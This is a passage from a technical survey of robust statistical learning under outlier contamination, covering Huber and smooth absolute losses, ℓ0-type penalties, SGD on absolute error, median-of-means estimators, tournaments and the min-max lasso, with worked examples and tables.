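Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ_0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, attribute this failure to the abrupt removal of points. They divide the penalty by the residual, so the penalty on a non-zero o is δ|o/r|, which is close to a constant δ when o is close to r. The best o is then r − δ/r for |r| above √δ, and zero below. This leaves a residual of δ/r, but the penalty also depends on r and cancels most of the remaining pull on the model. The net pull is δ²/r³, which is 0.001 at δ = 1 and r = 10. The pull rises to √δ at |r| = √δ and then falls quickly without a jump, which makes the loss a smoothed truncated square. The loss is still non-convex, but a good point that the first fit misses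 by a little too much keeps some influence and can help correct the fit.

A more common remedy is a good starting point. She and Owen start from a separate robust regression in nearly all versions of their method. Many such regressions fit the model to small random subsets of the data, in the hope that one subset contains no outliers. With ε = 20%, a subset of 10 points contains no outliers about one time in nine, and a subset of 50 points about one time in 70,000. Since each subset needs roughly as many points as the model has parameters, the method is impractical for large models. She and colleagues developed a procedure that has weaker requirements for the starting point and needs far fewer subsets on ordinary data.

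Theory supports the view that the starting point matters. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) studies losses that flatten out or nearly do, and gives cases where training reaches the good local minimum if the initial parameters are small enough and diverges otherwise. But Katayama and Fujisawa proved that the alternating algorithm's error after k rounds is at most ρ^k times the initial error plus a term for ordinary noise, so the effect of the starting point vanishes as k grows if ρ is below 1. Their version weights the penalties using a preliminary estimate, which must already be close to the truth for the bound to hold.

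Some rejection is possible without losing convexity. *Linearly-involved Moreau-Enhanced-over-Subspace Model* (Yukawa, Kaneko and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss that is flat for large residuals but curves downward only slightly on the way there. If another term in the objective curves upward enough to compensate, the whole objective is convex and has no bad local minima. A ridge penalty can serve as that term, so a penalty on the parameters, useless against outliers on its own, can help in combination with such a loss. Each example's downward curvature scales with the square of its input, so extreme inputs need more compensation. The point at x = 30 needs 900 times as much as a point at x = 1, and a ridge penalty that strong noticeably shrinks the model's parameters.

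### Choosing λ

A large λ turns the Huber loss into the squared loss, and a small one turns it into absolute error. In the one-parameter model, the bias of the Huber fit is proportional to λ if ε is below one half and λ is small compared with the outliers, so halving λ halves the bias. But a tiny λ discards information about the size of small errors on clean points. The median also discards this information, which makes its variance 57% higher than the mean's under Gaussian noise.

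It is useful to set the threshold relative to σ, the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. A popular fixed choice is 2.5σ, which flags about 12 of every 1,000 clean points when the noise is normal. The largest of n normal errors is about σ√(2 log n), which She and Owen use as a starting value for λ, with a correction for points with extreme inputs. In the cubic problem, with σ = 0.3 and n = 200, this gives 0.98, close to the λ = 1 of the worked example. About 8% of the outliers there, those with corruptions smaller than 1, would fall below the threshold, where they do little harm. For p = 0 the threshold on the residual is √(2λ), so the same cut-off needs λ ≈ 0.48.

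In practice σ is unknown, and the outliers inflate the obvious estimates of it. Cross-validation, which picks the λ that best predicts held-out data, doesn't solve this, because a large error on a held-out point can mean either a bad λ or an outlier. She and Owen instead score each λ by how well the model fits the unflagged points, plus a penalty for each flagged point. This works if there aren't too many outliers, and She and Owen never let the method flag more than half the data.

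In *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Sasai and Fujisawa (2025) start with an overestimate of the average absolute noise. They fit the model with the Huber loss, re-estimate the noise from the residuals by median-of-means, and repeat. The estimate falls toward the true value, and the final error is the same as if they had known the noise from the start. They don't need to know how many outliers there are, although their guarantee for the model's constant term assumes that at most one example in 1,000 is an outlier.

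Beyhum's *Inference robust to outliers with ℓ_1-norm penalization* (2019) avoids the noise estimate by minimising the square root of the average squared error instead of the average itself. The penalty level then depends only on the sample size and the shape of the noise distribution. The results require the outlier fraction to shrink toward zero as the data grow, so they do not cover a dataset that stays 20% corrupted. An alternative, preferred by She and colleagues, is to fix the maximum number of outliers q, which people may find easier to guess than a penalty.

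### Smooth absolute-type losses

The slope of the Huber loss has corners, and so does the absolute loss itself, which causes difficulties for training methods that use curvature. Smooth versions round these corners off. The oldest in common use is the log-cosh loss, κ² · log cosh(r/κ), whose slope is κ · tanh(r/κ). *Robust Posterior Projection for Bayesian Inference Under Order Restrictions* (2026) gives its outlier variable as r − κ · tanh(r/κ). At κ = 1 this is 9 for a residual of 10, the same as with the Huber loss, and 0.009 for a residual of 0.3. Because the variable is nonzero for every nonzero residual, it does not clearly separate outliers from other points.

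Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, propose two losses that follow |r| more closely: √(r² + c), with a small constant c, and r · tanh(r). The square-root loss is convex, and its slope, r/√(r² + c), never exceeds 1. The slope of r · tanh(r) rises to about 1.2 near r = 1.2 and then falls back toward 1, so moderately wrong points have slightly more influence than extreme ones. Like absolute error, neither loss rejects extreme points, whose influence stays near 1.

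The loss r · tanh(r) has a single minimum for one example, but its sum over several examples can have more. When a single constant is fit to two targets at −3 and 3, the total loss has minima near −2.4 and 2.4 and a peak at 0. This contradicts Noel and colleagues' argument that r · tanh(r) adds no local minima because it has a single valley.

The comparison of losses uses a straight-line fit and small neural networks with corrupted training labels and clean test data. The line was fitted to 1,000 good points and a cluster of 500 outliers. The network columns give the root-mean-square test error, averaged over 30 runs for the concrete dataset and 50 for the others.

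| Loss | Line fit, ε = 33%: error in slope | House prices, ε = 20% | Wine quality, ε = 20% | Concrete strength, ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 53.4% | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.242 |
| Huber | 23.3% | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.269 |
| Log-cosh | 21.9% | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.218 |
| √(r² + c) | 19.9% | 0.206 | 0.162 | 0.214 |
| r · tanh(r) | 5.3% | 0.202 | 0.179 | 0.214 |

On wine quality, the square-root loss cut the error by almost a quarter compared with squared loss. On house prices, all five losses were within 5% of each other, and log-cosh was slightly better than the rest. On the line fit, r · tanh(r) did far better than the other losses, but all of them used the same step size from the same start, so part of its lead may come from faster training.

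The scale of the data explains some of the small gains. Noel and colleagues scaled the network data to between 0 and 1 and corrupted labels by 0.5, while log-cosh with κ = 1 only starts to flatten around a residual of 1. At 0.5 its slope is 0.46, against 0.5 for squared loss, so it barely reduces the outliers' influence. The square-root loss with c = 0.01, the value they use for illustration, flattens around 0.1. Huber loss did worse than squared loss on the concrete data, which also looks like a problem of settings, since a Huber loss with a high enough threshold is the squared loss.

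## Why can the loss on clean data stay almost flat as outliers increase?

The simplest contamination curve to work out by hand comes from fitting a single constant. Suppose the clean values follow a standard normal distribution, so the right answer is 0, and every outlier equals 100. With plenty of data, squared loss gives the mean of all the values, which is 100ε. Absolute error gives the median m, which has half of all the values below it. The outliers all lie above m, so that half has to consist of clean values:

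(1 − ε) · Φ(m) = ½

where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m. At ε = 20%, Φ(m) has to be 0.625, which gives m = 0.32.

If we define the loss as the squared error without the factor ½, an answer that is off by m has a clean loss of 1 + m². The 1 is the variance of the clean values, which no constant answer can reduce, so the excess clean loss is m².

| ε | Mean | Excess clean loss of mean | Median | Excess clean loss of median |
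|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 20 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 30 | 900 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 40 | 1,600 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 45% | 45 | 2,025 | 1.34 | 1.78 |

The median's clean loss is nearly flat at first and then bends upward. The first 10% of outliers raise it by 2%, while going from 40% to 45% adds 0.85, almost as much as the variance of the clean values. Some of the early flatness comes from squaring the median's error. The error grows in proportion to ε from the start, at about 1.25ε, but its square is very small when ε is small.

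### Bounded pulls, cancellation and the clean majority

Under absolute error, every point's gradient has magnitude 1, however far the point is from the estimate. If the clean data have mean 0 and a fraction ε = 10% of the points are outliers, moving the outliers from 100 to a million raises the mean from 10 to 100,000 but does not change the median.

The outliers' total pull, as a share of all the data, is ε. The clean points resist it. When the constant moves up by a small amount m, about 0.40m of the clean points switch from above it to below it, because the standard normal density at its centre is 0.40. Each switch changes the balance by 2, so the clean points pull back with a force of about 0.80 · (1 − ε) · m. The two forces balance at

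m ≈ ε / (0.80 · (1 − ε))

This approximation divides the outliers' pull by the curvature of the clean loss, and it is good up to about 20% outliers. Beyond that, each additional outlier moves the median further than the last, because clean points become sparser away from the centre. Their density is 0.25 at m = 0.97 and 0.16 at m = 1.34. Past 50%, the clean points can no longer balance the outliers, and the median jumps to 100.

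Outliers on opposite sides cancel out. If each outlier is equally likely to be 100 or −100, both the median and the mean of a very large sample stay close to 0 for any ε below 100%. The mean is much less accurate in smaller samples. With 1,000 values and ε = 40%, it is typically off by about 2, while the median is off by about 0.07.

### SGD on the absolute error

In regression, wrong labels can cancel even if they all err in the same direction. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, proved this for a linear model that sees each example once. Every label is

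y = ⟨x, w*⟩ + noise + b

where w* is the true parameter vector and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The corruption b is zero with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise have any value, but it must be independent of x and the noise. The inputs x are normal with mean zero. Each SGD step uses only the sign of the residual:

w ← w + η · sign(r) · x

The step size η shrinks like 1/√t at step t, and the final answer is the average of all the parameter vectors along the way. After n examples, the expected excess clean loss is of order

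σ²d / ((1 − ε̃)² · n)

where d is the number of inputs per example. There are further terms for the starting point and the step size, which also shrink like 1/n up to logarithms, and terms that shrink faster. None of them contains the size of the outliers. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε or σ either.

The theorem counts outliers by an effective fraction ε̃, which gives less weight to small corruptions:

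ε̃ = ε · (1 − average of exp(−b²/2σ²) over the outliers)

A label error of 3σ counts as 99% of an outlier, an error of σ as 39%, and an error of 0.1σ as 0.5%. If 40% of the labels are wrong by only 0.1σ, the effective outlier fraction is 0.2%.

A label that is far too high moves w in the direction of its x. Since x and −x are equally likely and the corruption doesn't depend on x, these moves cancel on average. They don't cancel for an intercept, because its input is always 1. If 40% of the labels were 100σ too high, a model with an intercept would still learn the right slopes, but the intercept would end up 0.97σ too high, as in the table above.

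The 1/n rate is faster than the 1/√n that standard theory gives for losses like the absolute error, which has a corner at zero and no curvature elsewhere. The faster rate is possible because the normal noise smooths out the corner. Pesme and Flammarion show that the expected loss is quadratic near w* and grows linearly far from it. For inputs with variance 1, its curvature at w* is 0.80 · (1 − ε̃)/σ, the same as the stiffness in the median example.

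In simulations where more than half of the labels were wrong, some by 1,000, five passes of SGD on the absolute error nearly matched a least-squares method trained only on the clean points. The Huber loss did equally well with a well-chosen threshold, but it was slower and reached a worse answer when the threshold was five times too large.

### Fewer useful examples

A method that knew which examples were outliers could delete them and train on the other (1 − ε)n, and its error would grow like 1/(1 − ε). In the theorem, the error grows like 1/(1 − ε)² because training with absolute error keeps the outliers. Each outlier pulls the parameters in a random direction, so it adds as much scatter as a clean example but does nothing to pull them back toward the truth. The scatter from n examples grows like √n, while the pull toward the truth grows like (1 − ε)n. The squared ratio of the two is 1/((1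 − ε)²n), so n examples with outliers give about the same error as (1 − ε)²n clean ones.

| ε | Data needed to match a clean dataset, outliers deleted | Data needed, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 2.78 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

This loss of data barely changes a contamination curve when there is far more data than the fit needs. With 100 inputs, 100,000 examples and σ = 1, the standard formula for the precision of absolute-error regression gives an excess clean loss of about 0.0016 with no outliers and 0.0044 with 40% large ones. Ordinary noise adds 1 to the clean loss in both cases, so the plotted curve looks horizontal even though the excess almost triples. With only 1,000 examples, the excess would be roughly 100 times as large and the rise would be easy to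 see.

Pesme and Flammarion left open whether the factor 1 − ε in the error bound must be squared. It must if an outlier's error can replace the ordinary noise instead of being added to it. Even without looking at the inputs, the adversary can then choose the outliers' errors so that the errors of all the labels together follow an exact normal distribution with standard deviation σ/(1 − ε). No method can then tell the outliers from the clean labels, and the best possible error is that of least squares with this larger noise, σ²d/((1 − ε)²n). At ε = 50%, this is equivalent to doubling σ.

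d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved a matching guarantee for the Huber loss. They call a label clean if its error is at most 1 and let the rest be arbitrary, provided that the adversary fixes all the errors before seeing the inputs. The squared error is then at most a constant times d/((1 − ε)²n), as long as n is at least a constant times d/(1 − ε)². So 99% outliers are tolerable in principle, but the model needs on the order of 10,000 examples per input. Their proof generalises the calculation for the median: it bounds the gradient of the loss at the true parameters from above and the curvature around them from below, and the ratio limits the error.

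The guarantee also covers non-normal inputs if the errors are symmetric around zero and no change in the parameters affects mainly the predictions for a few examples. The example at x = 30 in the earlier slope problem violates the second condition.

For normal inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues give a simpler algorithm built only from medians. To estimate the j-th parameter, it divides each label by the j-th input, x_j, and takes the median. Each ratio equals the true parameter plus an error, which is the rest of the label divided by x_j and is positive as often as negative. The algorithm then subtracts the fitted predictions from fresh labels and repeats. Its running time is proportional to the size of the data, and it loses only a factor of log d in accuracy.

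### Outliers that follow the inputs

The curve changes if the wrong labels can depend on x. Take a one-input model y = wx with a true slope of 0, normal inputs and σ = 1. An adversary gives outliers a huge positive label when x is positive and a huge negative label when x is negative. Now every outlier pulls the slope upward, and nothing cancels. Setting this pull against the restoring force from the clean examples gives a fitted slope, with unlimited data, of

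w = s/√(1 − s²), where s = ε/(1 − ε)

| ε | Slope error, labels wrong regardless of x | Slope error, labels follow x | Excess clean loss, labels follow x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 45% | 0 | 1.42 | 2.03 |

The fit is still fairly good at 10% or 20% outliers, but more data would not improve it. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that absolute-error regression with several inputs has an error of at most order σ(√(d/n) + ε) against such labels. The first term is sampling error and vanishes as n grows, but the second does not.

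*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that under Huber's mixture, in which outliers can be anything, no method can reach zero error at a constant ε, because two different true means can produce the same data. Suppose the clean values are normal with variance 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.28. These two distributions overlap so much that mixing each with 10% of suitable outliers can make the results identical. Any estimator then gives the same answer in both cases and must be off by at least 0.14 in one of them. This equals the median's error at ε = 10%, so for normal data no method has a better worst case than the median's column in the first table. If the true mean is 0, the outliers that make the mixtures identical all lie above 0.14, and most of them look like ordinary values.

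With clean inputs, the floor under absolute-error regression is not absolute. Pesme and Flammarion describe oblivious corruption as the only kind under which the error can go to zero, but the slow, logarithmic decrease that Diakonikolas and colleagues found is an exception. With one input, they achieve it by fitting with absolute error to only the examples with |x| ≥ t, where t is a chosen cut-off. The same label error changes the slope less when x is large, so the error is of order

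(σ/t) · (1/√n(t) + ε)

where n(t) is the number of examples that remain. With a million examples and t = 3, about 2,700 remain. At ε = 10%, the expression falls from about 0.1σ to 0.04σ. A higher cut-off divides ε by more but leaves fewer examples, which is why the improvement is only logarithmic in n. The trick does not carry over directly to many inputs, because random high-dimensional vectors all have nearly the same length, and a cut-off would keep either almost all of them or almost none.

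### Discarding as few points as possible

Many robust methods need ε as an input, to know how many points to throw away. Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, make the number of outliers the thing to minimise. The task is to estimate the mean of points in d dimensions when an adversary who has seen the data replaces a share ε of them. Each point gets an outlier indicator h between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the point is clean. The method looks for the mean x and the indicators with the fewest non-zero entries, subject to a limit on the spread of the points that remain:

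(1/n) · Σ (1 − h_i) · (y_i − x)(y_i − x)ᵀ has no eigenvalue above c²σ²

The variance around x must be at most c²σ² in every direction, where c is a constant slightly above 1 and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean data. The method therefore requires the scale of the clean data but not the number of outliers.

The variance limit works because outliers can't shift the average much without raising the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by Δ, the variance in that direction rises by about Δ²/ε. In the first example of this section, outliers at 100 with ε = 10% shift the mean by 10 and raise the variance from 1 to about 900, close to 10²/0.1 = 1,000. So outliers that keep the variance within a constant multiple of σ² can shift the average by at most about σ√ε.

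The proof compares the clean points with the points that the method keeps. The clean set contains about (1 − ε)n points. Discarding exactly the true outliers is always allowed, so the method keeps at least as many. The two sets therefore share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. Both sets have limited variance, so a small share β of the points in either set can change its average by at most about 2σ√β. The averages of both sets are therefore close to the average of the points they share, and so to each other. Any solution that discards few enough points will do, so the search need not find the true minimum.

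The resulting error is of order σ√ε and does not depend on d once n is large enough. This is worse than the order σε for normal data because the method assumes only bounded variance, so a share ε of the clean points may lie at a distance σ/√ε from the mean. Nobody can tell whether an adversary has added or removed such points, and no method has a better dependence on ε under this assumption.

*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, 2021) minimises the ℓ_p penalty on h, with p between 0 and 1, because minimising the number of non-zero entries is too slow in practice. The exact solution tolerates any ε below one half. The algorithm starts from the median of each coordinate, then alternates between finding the indicators with the smallest penalty for the current mean and recomputing the mean with weights 1 − h. The variance limit starts loose, since the first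 mean may be far off, and tightens each round. For p = 1 the first step is a convex problem, and the whole algorithm runs in nearly linear time.

Each round multiplies the bound on the distance to the truth by

γ(ε) = √(ε / ((1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)))

and adds a term for the unavoidable error. At ε = 10% the factor is 0.37, and at 20% it is 0.65. It reaches 1 at ε = 1 − 1/√2, about 29%, and beyond that the bound no longer shrinks. This is the algorithm's breakdown point according to the theory.

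The algorithm still needs an upper limit on ε, which can be anything up to 29%. A looser limit weakens the guarantee. Whatever the true ε is, one factor in the error bound is about 5 if the user sets the limit to 20% and about 140 if they set it to 29%. So not knowing ε is fine as long as the user is sure it is well below 29%.

In an experiment with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Deshmukh and colleagues placed the outliers in two clusters, as far from the centre as the clean points. For p = 1, the error was 0.013 at both ε = 10% and ε = 20%. For p = 0.5, it rose from 0.006 to 0.007. An older method, which repeatedly removes points that stick out along the direction of greatest variance, had errors of 0.124 and 0.131. With heavy-tailed data in 1,000 dimensions, the error for p = 1 rose from 0.016 to 0.019, while the older method's rose from 0.016 to 0.085.

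These curves are flatter than what a user would see because they measure the distance to the average of the surviving clean points. In the first experiment, that average is about 0.33 away from the true mean at ε = 10% and 0.35 at 20%. The algorithm there also took as input the exact distance between its starting point and the true mean, which no one knows in practice.

It is harder to know how accurate an estimate is than to get an accurate one. If ε is known, an error bound directly gives a confidence set, a region that contains the true parameter with high probability. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* studies the case where ε is unknown.

 

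*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that the difficulty of constructing a confidence interval depends critically on whether the outlier fraction ε is known, because the interval must allow for outliers even when the data contain none.

### How the best loss changes with ε

The formulas so far give orders of magnitude. When the number of examples n and the number of inputs d are both large, with a fixed ratio between them, the errors can be calculated exactly. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear regression with squared, absolute and Huber loss, each with a ridge penalty. The inputs are normally distributed. In the plotted cases, an outlier's label is noise unrelated to its input.

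With ten examples per input and outlier noise of five times the clean variance, squared loss and Huber loss are both close to the best possible method when ε is small, and absolute error is worse. The best ridge penalty is close to the variance of the clean noise when ε is near 0 and grows without limit as ε approaches 1. The best Huber threshold depends on how noisy the outliers are. At ε = 30%, it becomes infinite once the outlier noise is small enough, which turns Huber loss into squared loss. Huber loss has a real advantage only for very noisy outliers at intermediate values of ε. If the outliers are rare, this advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

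These comparisons use test data with the same fraction of outliers, ε, as the training data. On such data the excess error rises with ε at first, but falls again once more than about half the examples are outliers. It disappears near ε = 1, where almost every test label is noise and a model that always predicts zero is nearly optimal. Excess error measured on test data with outliers can therefore fall while the model gets worse at the original task.

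With all three losses, some error on clean data remains however many examples are used, even though the outlier labels are random. The theorem for SGD on the absolute error doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a different kind of corruption. Here, replacing a label with noise removes its signal, so the size of the label's error depends on the input, and the outliers pull every coefficient toward zero. For squared loss with unlimited data and no penalty, the fitted coefficients are 1 − ε times the true ones, which gives an excess clean loss of ε² when the signal has variance 1. At ε = 30% with the noise levels above, absolute error shrinks the coefficients by about 15% instead of 30%, which reduces the excess loss from 0.09 to about 0.024.

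Vilucchio and colleagues show that the fitted coefficients still point in the right direction, and only their overall size is wrong. A small set of clean examples is enough to correct the size, but this bias remains without one.

A loss that rejects extreme points can do better than any of these, because a rejected outlier adds no scatter. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* extends the exact calculation to two non-convex losses. With each loss tuned optimally, Tukey's biweight, which is constant for large residuals, had a lower error than the Huber, Cauchy and squared losses. Simulations closely matched the predictions. The comparison covers one noise model, and the theory requires a small extra term that makes the loss rise again far from zero.

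For neural networks the guarantees are much looser. Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, proves that networks trained with a loss of bounded slope, such as the absolute or Huber loss, do nearly as well as the best network of the same kind once n is large. The bound assumes the weights are limited in size, and it can grow exponentially with depth. Unlike the theorem for linear models, it also depends on the size of the outliers, because it contains the root-mean-square size of the label noise, outliers included. With 10% of labels wrong by 100, that term is about 32, compared with 1 for clean data with unit noise, and its contribution shrinks only like 1/√n.

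## How do median-of-means methods work, and how many outliers can they take?

The robust losses described so far change how much each example's error costs. Median-of-means keeps the ordinary loss and replaces the average over the data with something that outliers cannot move as easily. It splits the data into K blocks of B examples, averages within each block and takes the median of the K averages. Here are nine values in three blocks:

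| Block | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9, 3, 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 1,000 | 338.3 |

The median of the block averages is 6, which is exactly right because the 1,000 should have been a 6 and the nine correct values average 6. The ordinary mean is 116.4. A second outlier in block 3 would not change the estimate, but if it replaced the 4 in block 1, two of the three blocks would be bad and the estimate would jump to 337. The estimate stays within the range of the clean block averages as long as fewer than half the blocks contain an outlier, no matter how large the outliers are or how many share a block.

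Median-of-means averages losses within blocks before taking the median because losses are skewed, and the plain median of skewed data does not estimate its mean. If a model's errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 but the median squared error is 0.45. Block averages are less skewed than individual losses, so their median is closer to the mean.

Median-of-means methods were originally meant for heavy-tailed data without outliers. For data with variance σ², a bound in Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, guarantees an error of at most about 30σ/√n from n values split into 14 blocks, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure. At the same failure probability, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 1,000σ/√n for the sample mean.

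### How large can a block be?

If outliers land at random, a block of size B is clean with probability (1 − ε)^B, which must exceed one half. An adversary can put every outlier in a different block, so the number of blocks K must be more than twice the number of outliers, which means B < 1/(2ε). The last column shows the median of the block averages without outliers for the squared errors above, whose mean is 1.

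| ε | Largest B, random outliers | Clean blocks at that B | Largest B, one outlier per block | Median of block averages (true mean 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 50.5% | 49 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 13 | 51% | 9 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 6 | 53% | 4 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 2 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.45 |

At 30% outliers, the blocks have shrunk to one example each, so minimising the median-of-means of the squared loss is the same as minimising the median squared residual, an older method called least median of squares. It can favour a model that fits just over half the examples very well, however badly it fits the rest.

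Even the block sizes in the table are too large for a small batch, because they give a clean majority only on average. If SGD splits a batch into 9 blocks of 13 at ε = 5%, at least five of the blocks contain an outlier in about 47% of steps. With 32 blocks of 4, half or more of the blocks contain an outlier in fewer than one step in 1,000.

The estimate can still be inaccurate when most blocks are clean. If 10% of the values in normal data are replaced by huge positive ones, the blocks containing them have the largest averages, so the overall median falls in the upper part of the clean blocks' averages. With unlimited data, the error is 0.14σ for block size B = 1, 0.28σ for B = 3 and 0.64σ for B = 6, and it has no limit at B = 7.

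### Choosing the number of blocks

Larger blocks reduce the error from skewness but increase the error from outliers, because each outlier contaminates more clean data. With blocks of size B, outliers contaminate up to a share εB of the blocks. Since block averages vary by about σ/√B, the contamination moves the median by about εB · σ/√B = εσ√B. Skewness separates the median of the block averages from the true mean by about σ/B. The two errors are equal at B = ε^(−2/3), where each is about σε^(2/3).

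de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that this is the right order for data with light tails, and work out two other cases. The table gives the error that remains however much data there is, leaving out constant factors.

| Clean data | Block size | Remaining error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance, nothing else known | about 1/(2.5ε) | σ√ε | B = 40, error 0.1σ |
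| Light tails, possibly skewed | about ε^(−2/3) | σε^(2/3) | B = 22, error 0.05σ |
| Symmetric, such as normal | fixed, for example 1 | σε | B = 1, error 0.01σ |

No estimator can improve on the errors in the first and third rows by more than a constant factor. The error in the second row is larger than the best possible error, which the trimmed mean achieves up to a constant factor.

The block size for the first row also gives an error of order σ√ε on well-behaved normal data, so the right choice depends on the shape of the clean data as well as on ε. The theorem for finite variance covers ε up to 40%, but for ε of 25% or more it uses blocks of one example, so it applies to the ordinary median, which always lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

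Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, show how the guarantee weakens as the outlier fraction ε approaches 50%. Their error bound for data with finite variance contains a factor that grows like (1 − 2ε)^(−3/2), which is 1.4 at ε = 10%, 11 at 40% and 32 at 45%. They also point out that the estimate is only as accurate as the average of a single clean block. If ε stays fixed as the dataset grows, the block size B cannot grow, so more data eventually stops helping. A user who doesn't know ε can use an overestimate, but this increases the error.

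### Comparing two models at a time

The obvious way to train with this estimator is to compute the median-of-means loss for every model and choose the model with the lowest. But the median is not linear, so the median of a difference is not the difference of two medians. Suppose models f and g have these average losses on three blocks:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
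| f | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| g | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| f − g | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Model g has the lower median loss, but f is better on two blocks out of three.

Comparing separate medians is also noisier. With normal noise of variance 1 and ten examples per block, even the perfect model's average squared loss has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across blocks. A model whose predictions are all 0.1 too high has an expected loss only 0.01 greater, so this variation hides the difference. Subtracting the two losses example by example removes the part they share, leaving a difference with a standard deviation of only 0.06. The variation in the difference shrinks as the two models get closer, but the variation in each loss does not. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, note that for this reason models that minimise the median-of-means loss directly cannot reach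 the fastest possible error rates.

Lugosi and Mendelson solve the problem with a tournament between models, for which they split the data into three parts.

1. A "referee" uses the first part to estimate how far apart the predictions of each pair of models are. If they are too close, the pair does not play, because the result would be unreliable.
2. All other pairs play a match on the second part. The model with the lower average loss on more than half the blocks wins. Models that win all their matches qualify for the last round, and with high probability these are the best model and others close to it.
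3. The third part decides among the qualifiers. This round is needed only when the true relationship may lie outside the set of candidate models, since a model can then be close to the best one and still predict noticeably worse.

For linear regression with d inputs, the winner's error is at most a constant times σ√(d/n), with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in d. The noise only needs a finite variance. Under the same assumptions, the best error bound for least squares grows like 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability, so cutting δ from 10% to 1% makes the bound ten times larger.

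*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes the same idea for estimating the mean of vectors. One point beats another if it is closer to most of the block averages. Each candidate is scored by its distance to the farthest point that beats it, and the estimate is the candidate with the smallest score. In one dimension this is the ordinary median-of-means. A computer cannot run a tournament by comparing every pair of candidates, because even a linear model has infinitely many.

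### The min-max estimator

Lecué and Lerasle (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning by Median-of-Means*, turn the tournament into an optimisation problem. If ℓ_f is the loss of model f, the best model solves

min over f, max over g, of E[ℓ_f − ℓ_g]

Median-of-means methods replace the expectation E with a median-of-means over the data. They score each f by the largest margin by which any rival beats it, then pick the f with the smallest score. With K = 1, this is ordinary least squares.

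The algorithm keeps two models, f and g, and repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the data and split them into K blocks.
2. On each block, compute the average loss of f minus that of g, and find the block with the median difference.
3. Move f one gradient step downhill on its loss on that block.
4. Shuffle again, find the new median block, and move g one step downhill on its own loss there.

The fourth step counts as ascent because the loss of g enters the objective with a minus sign. Each model therefore does ordinary gradient descent on its own loss and affects the other only through the choice of block. For the nine numbers from the start, with f = 5 and g = 7, the three blocks' differences in squared loss are −4, 0 and 1,329. The second block has the median difference and an average of 6, so f moves up and g moves down toward 6.

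Shuffling matters because with fixed blocks the two models can settle on a solution that fits only the current median block. In a simulation with 200 examples, reshuffling made the error fall faster and more smoothly. Reshuffling also makes it possible to detect outliers by counting how often each example appears in the median block. In another run, with 200 examples, 10 blocks and four outliers, the algorithm never chose a block containing an outlier in 5,000 iterations.

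Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"*, call that paper's theoretical contribution "somewhat overstated". They derive its main guarantee in about a page from two lemmas in their tournament paper. The first shows that any model far from the best one has a clearly higher loss on 99% of blocks, and the second that for closer models the noise in the comparison is small on 99% of blocks. Robustness to outliers follows easily because an adversary could spoil another 40% of the blocks without moving the median out of the right range.

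Their more serious doubt is whether descent finds a solution with the same guarantees in a reasonable time, since the objective is not convex in f or concave in g. Lecué and Lerasle's evidence is mostly simulations, in which the objective converges to zero with random blocks. Their 2017 version leaves the theory of convergence for later work.

### What one outlier does to the lasso

Lecué and Lerasle's main test compares the lasso with its min-max version. The data have 200 examples and 500 inputs, 10 of which affect the target, and the noise has variance 1. Every outlier has all its inputs equal to 1 and a target of 10,000. They raised the outlier fraction ε from 0% to 15% and averaged 70 runs at each level.

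The lasso's error in the coefficients was close to 0 without outliers, rose to about 550 with a single outlier, and stayed there as more were added. Lecué and Lerasle explain that the model was fitting the outlier instead of the other data. Setting all 500 coefficients to 20 fits the outlier's value of 10,000 exactly. That solution is about 450 away from the true coefficients, which accounts for most of the measured error.

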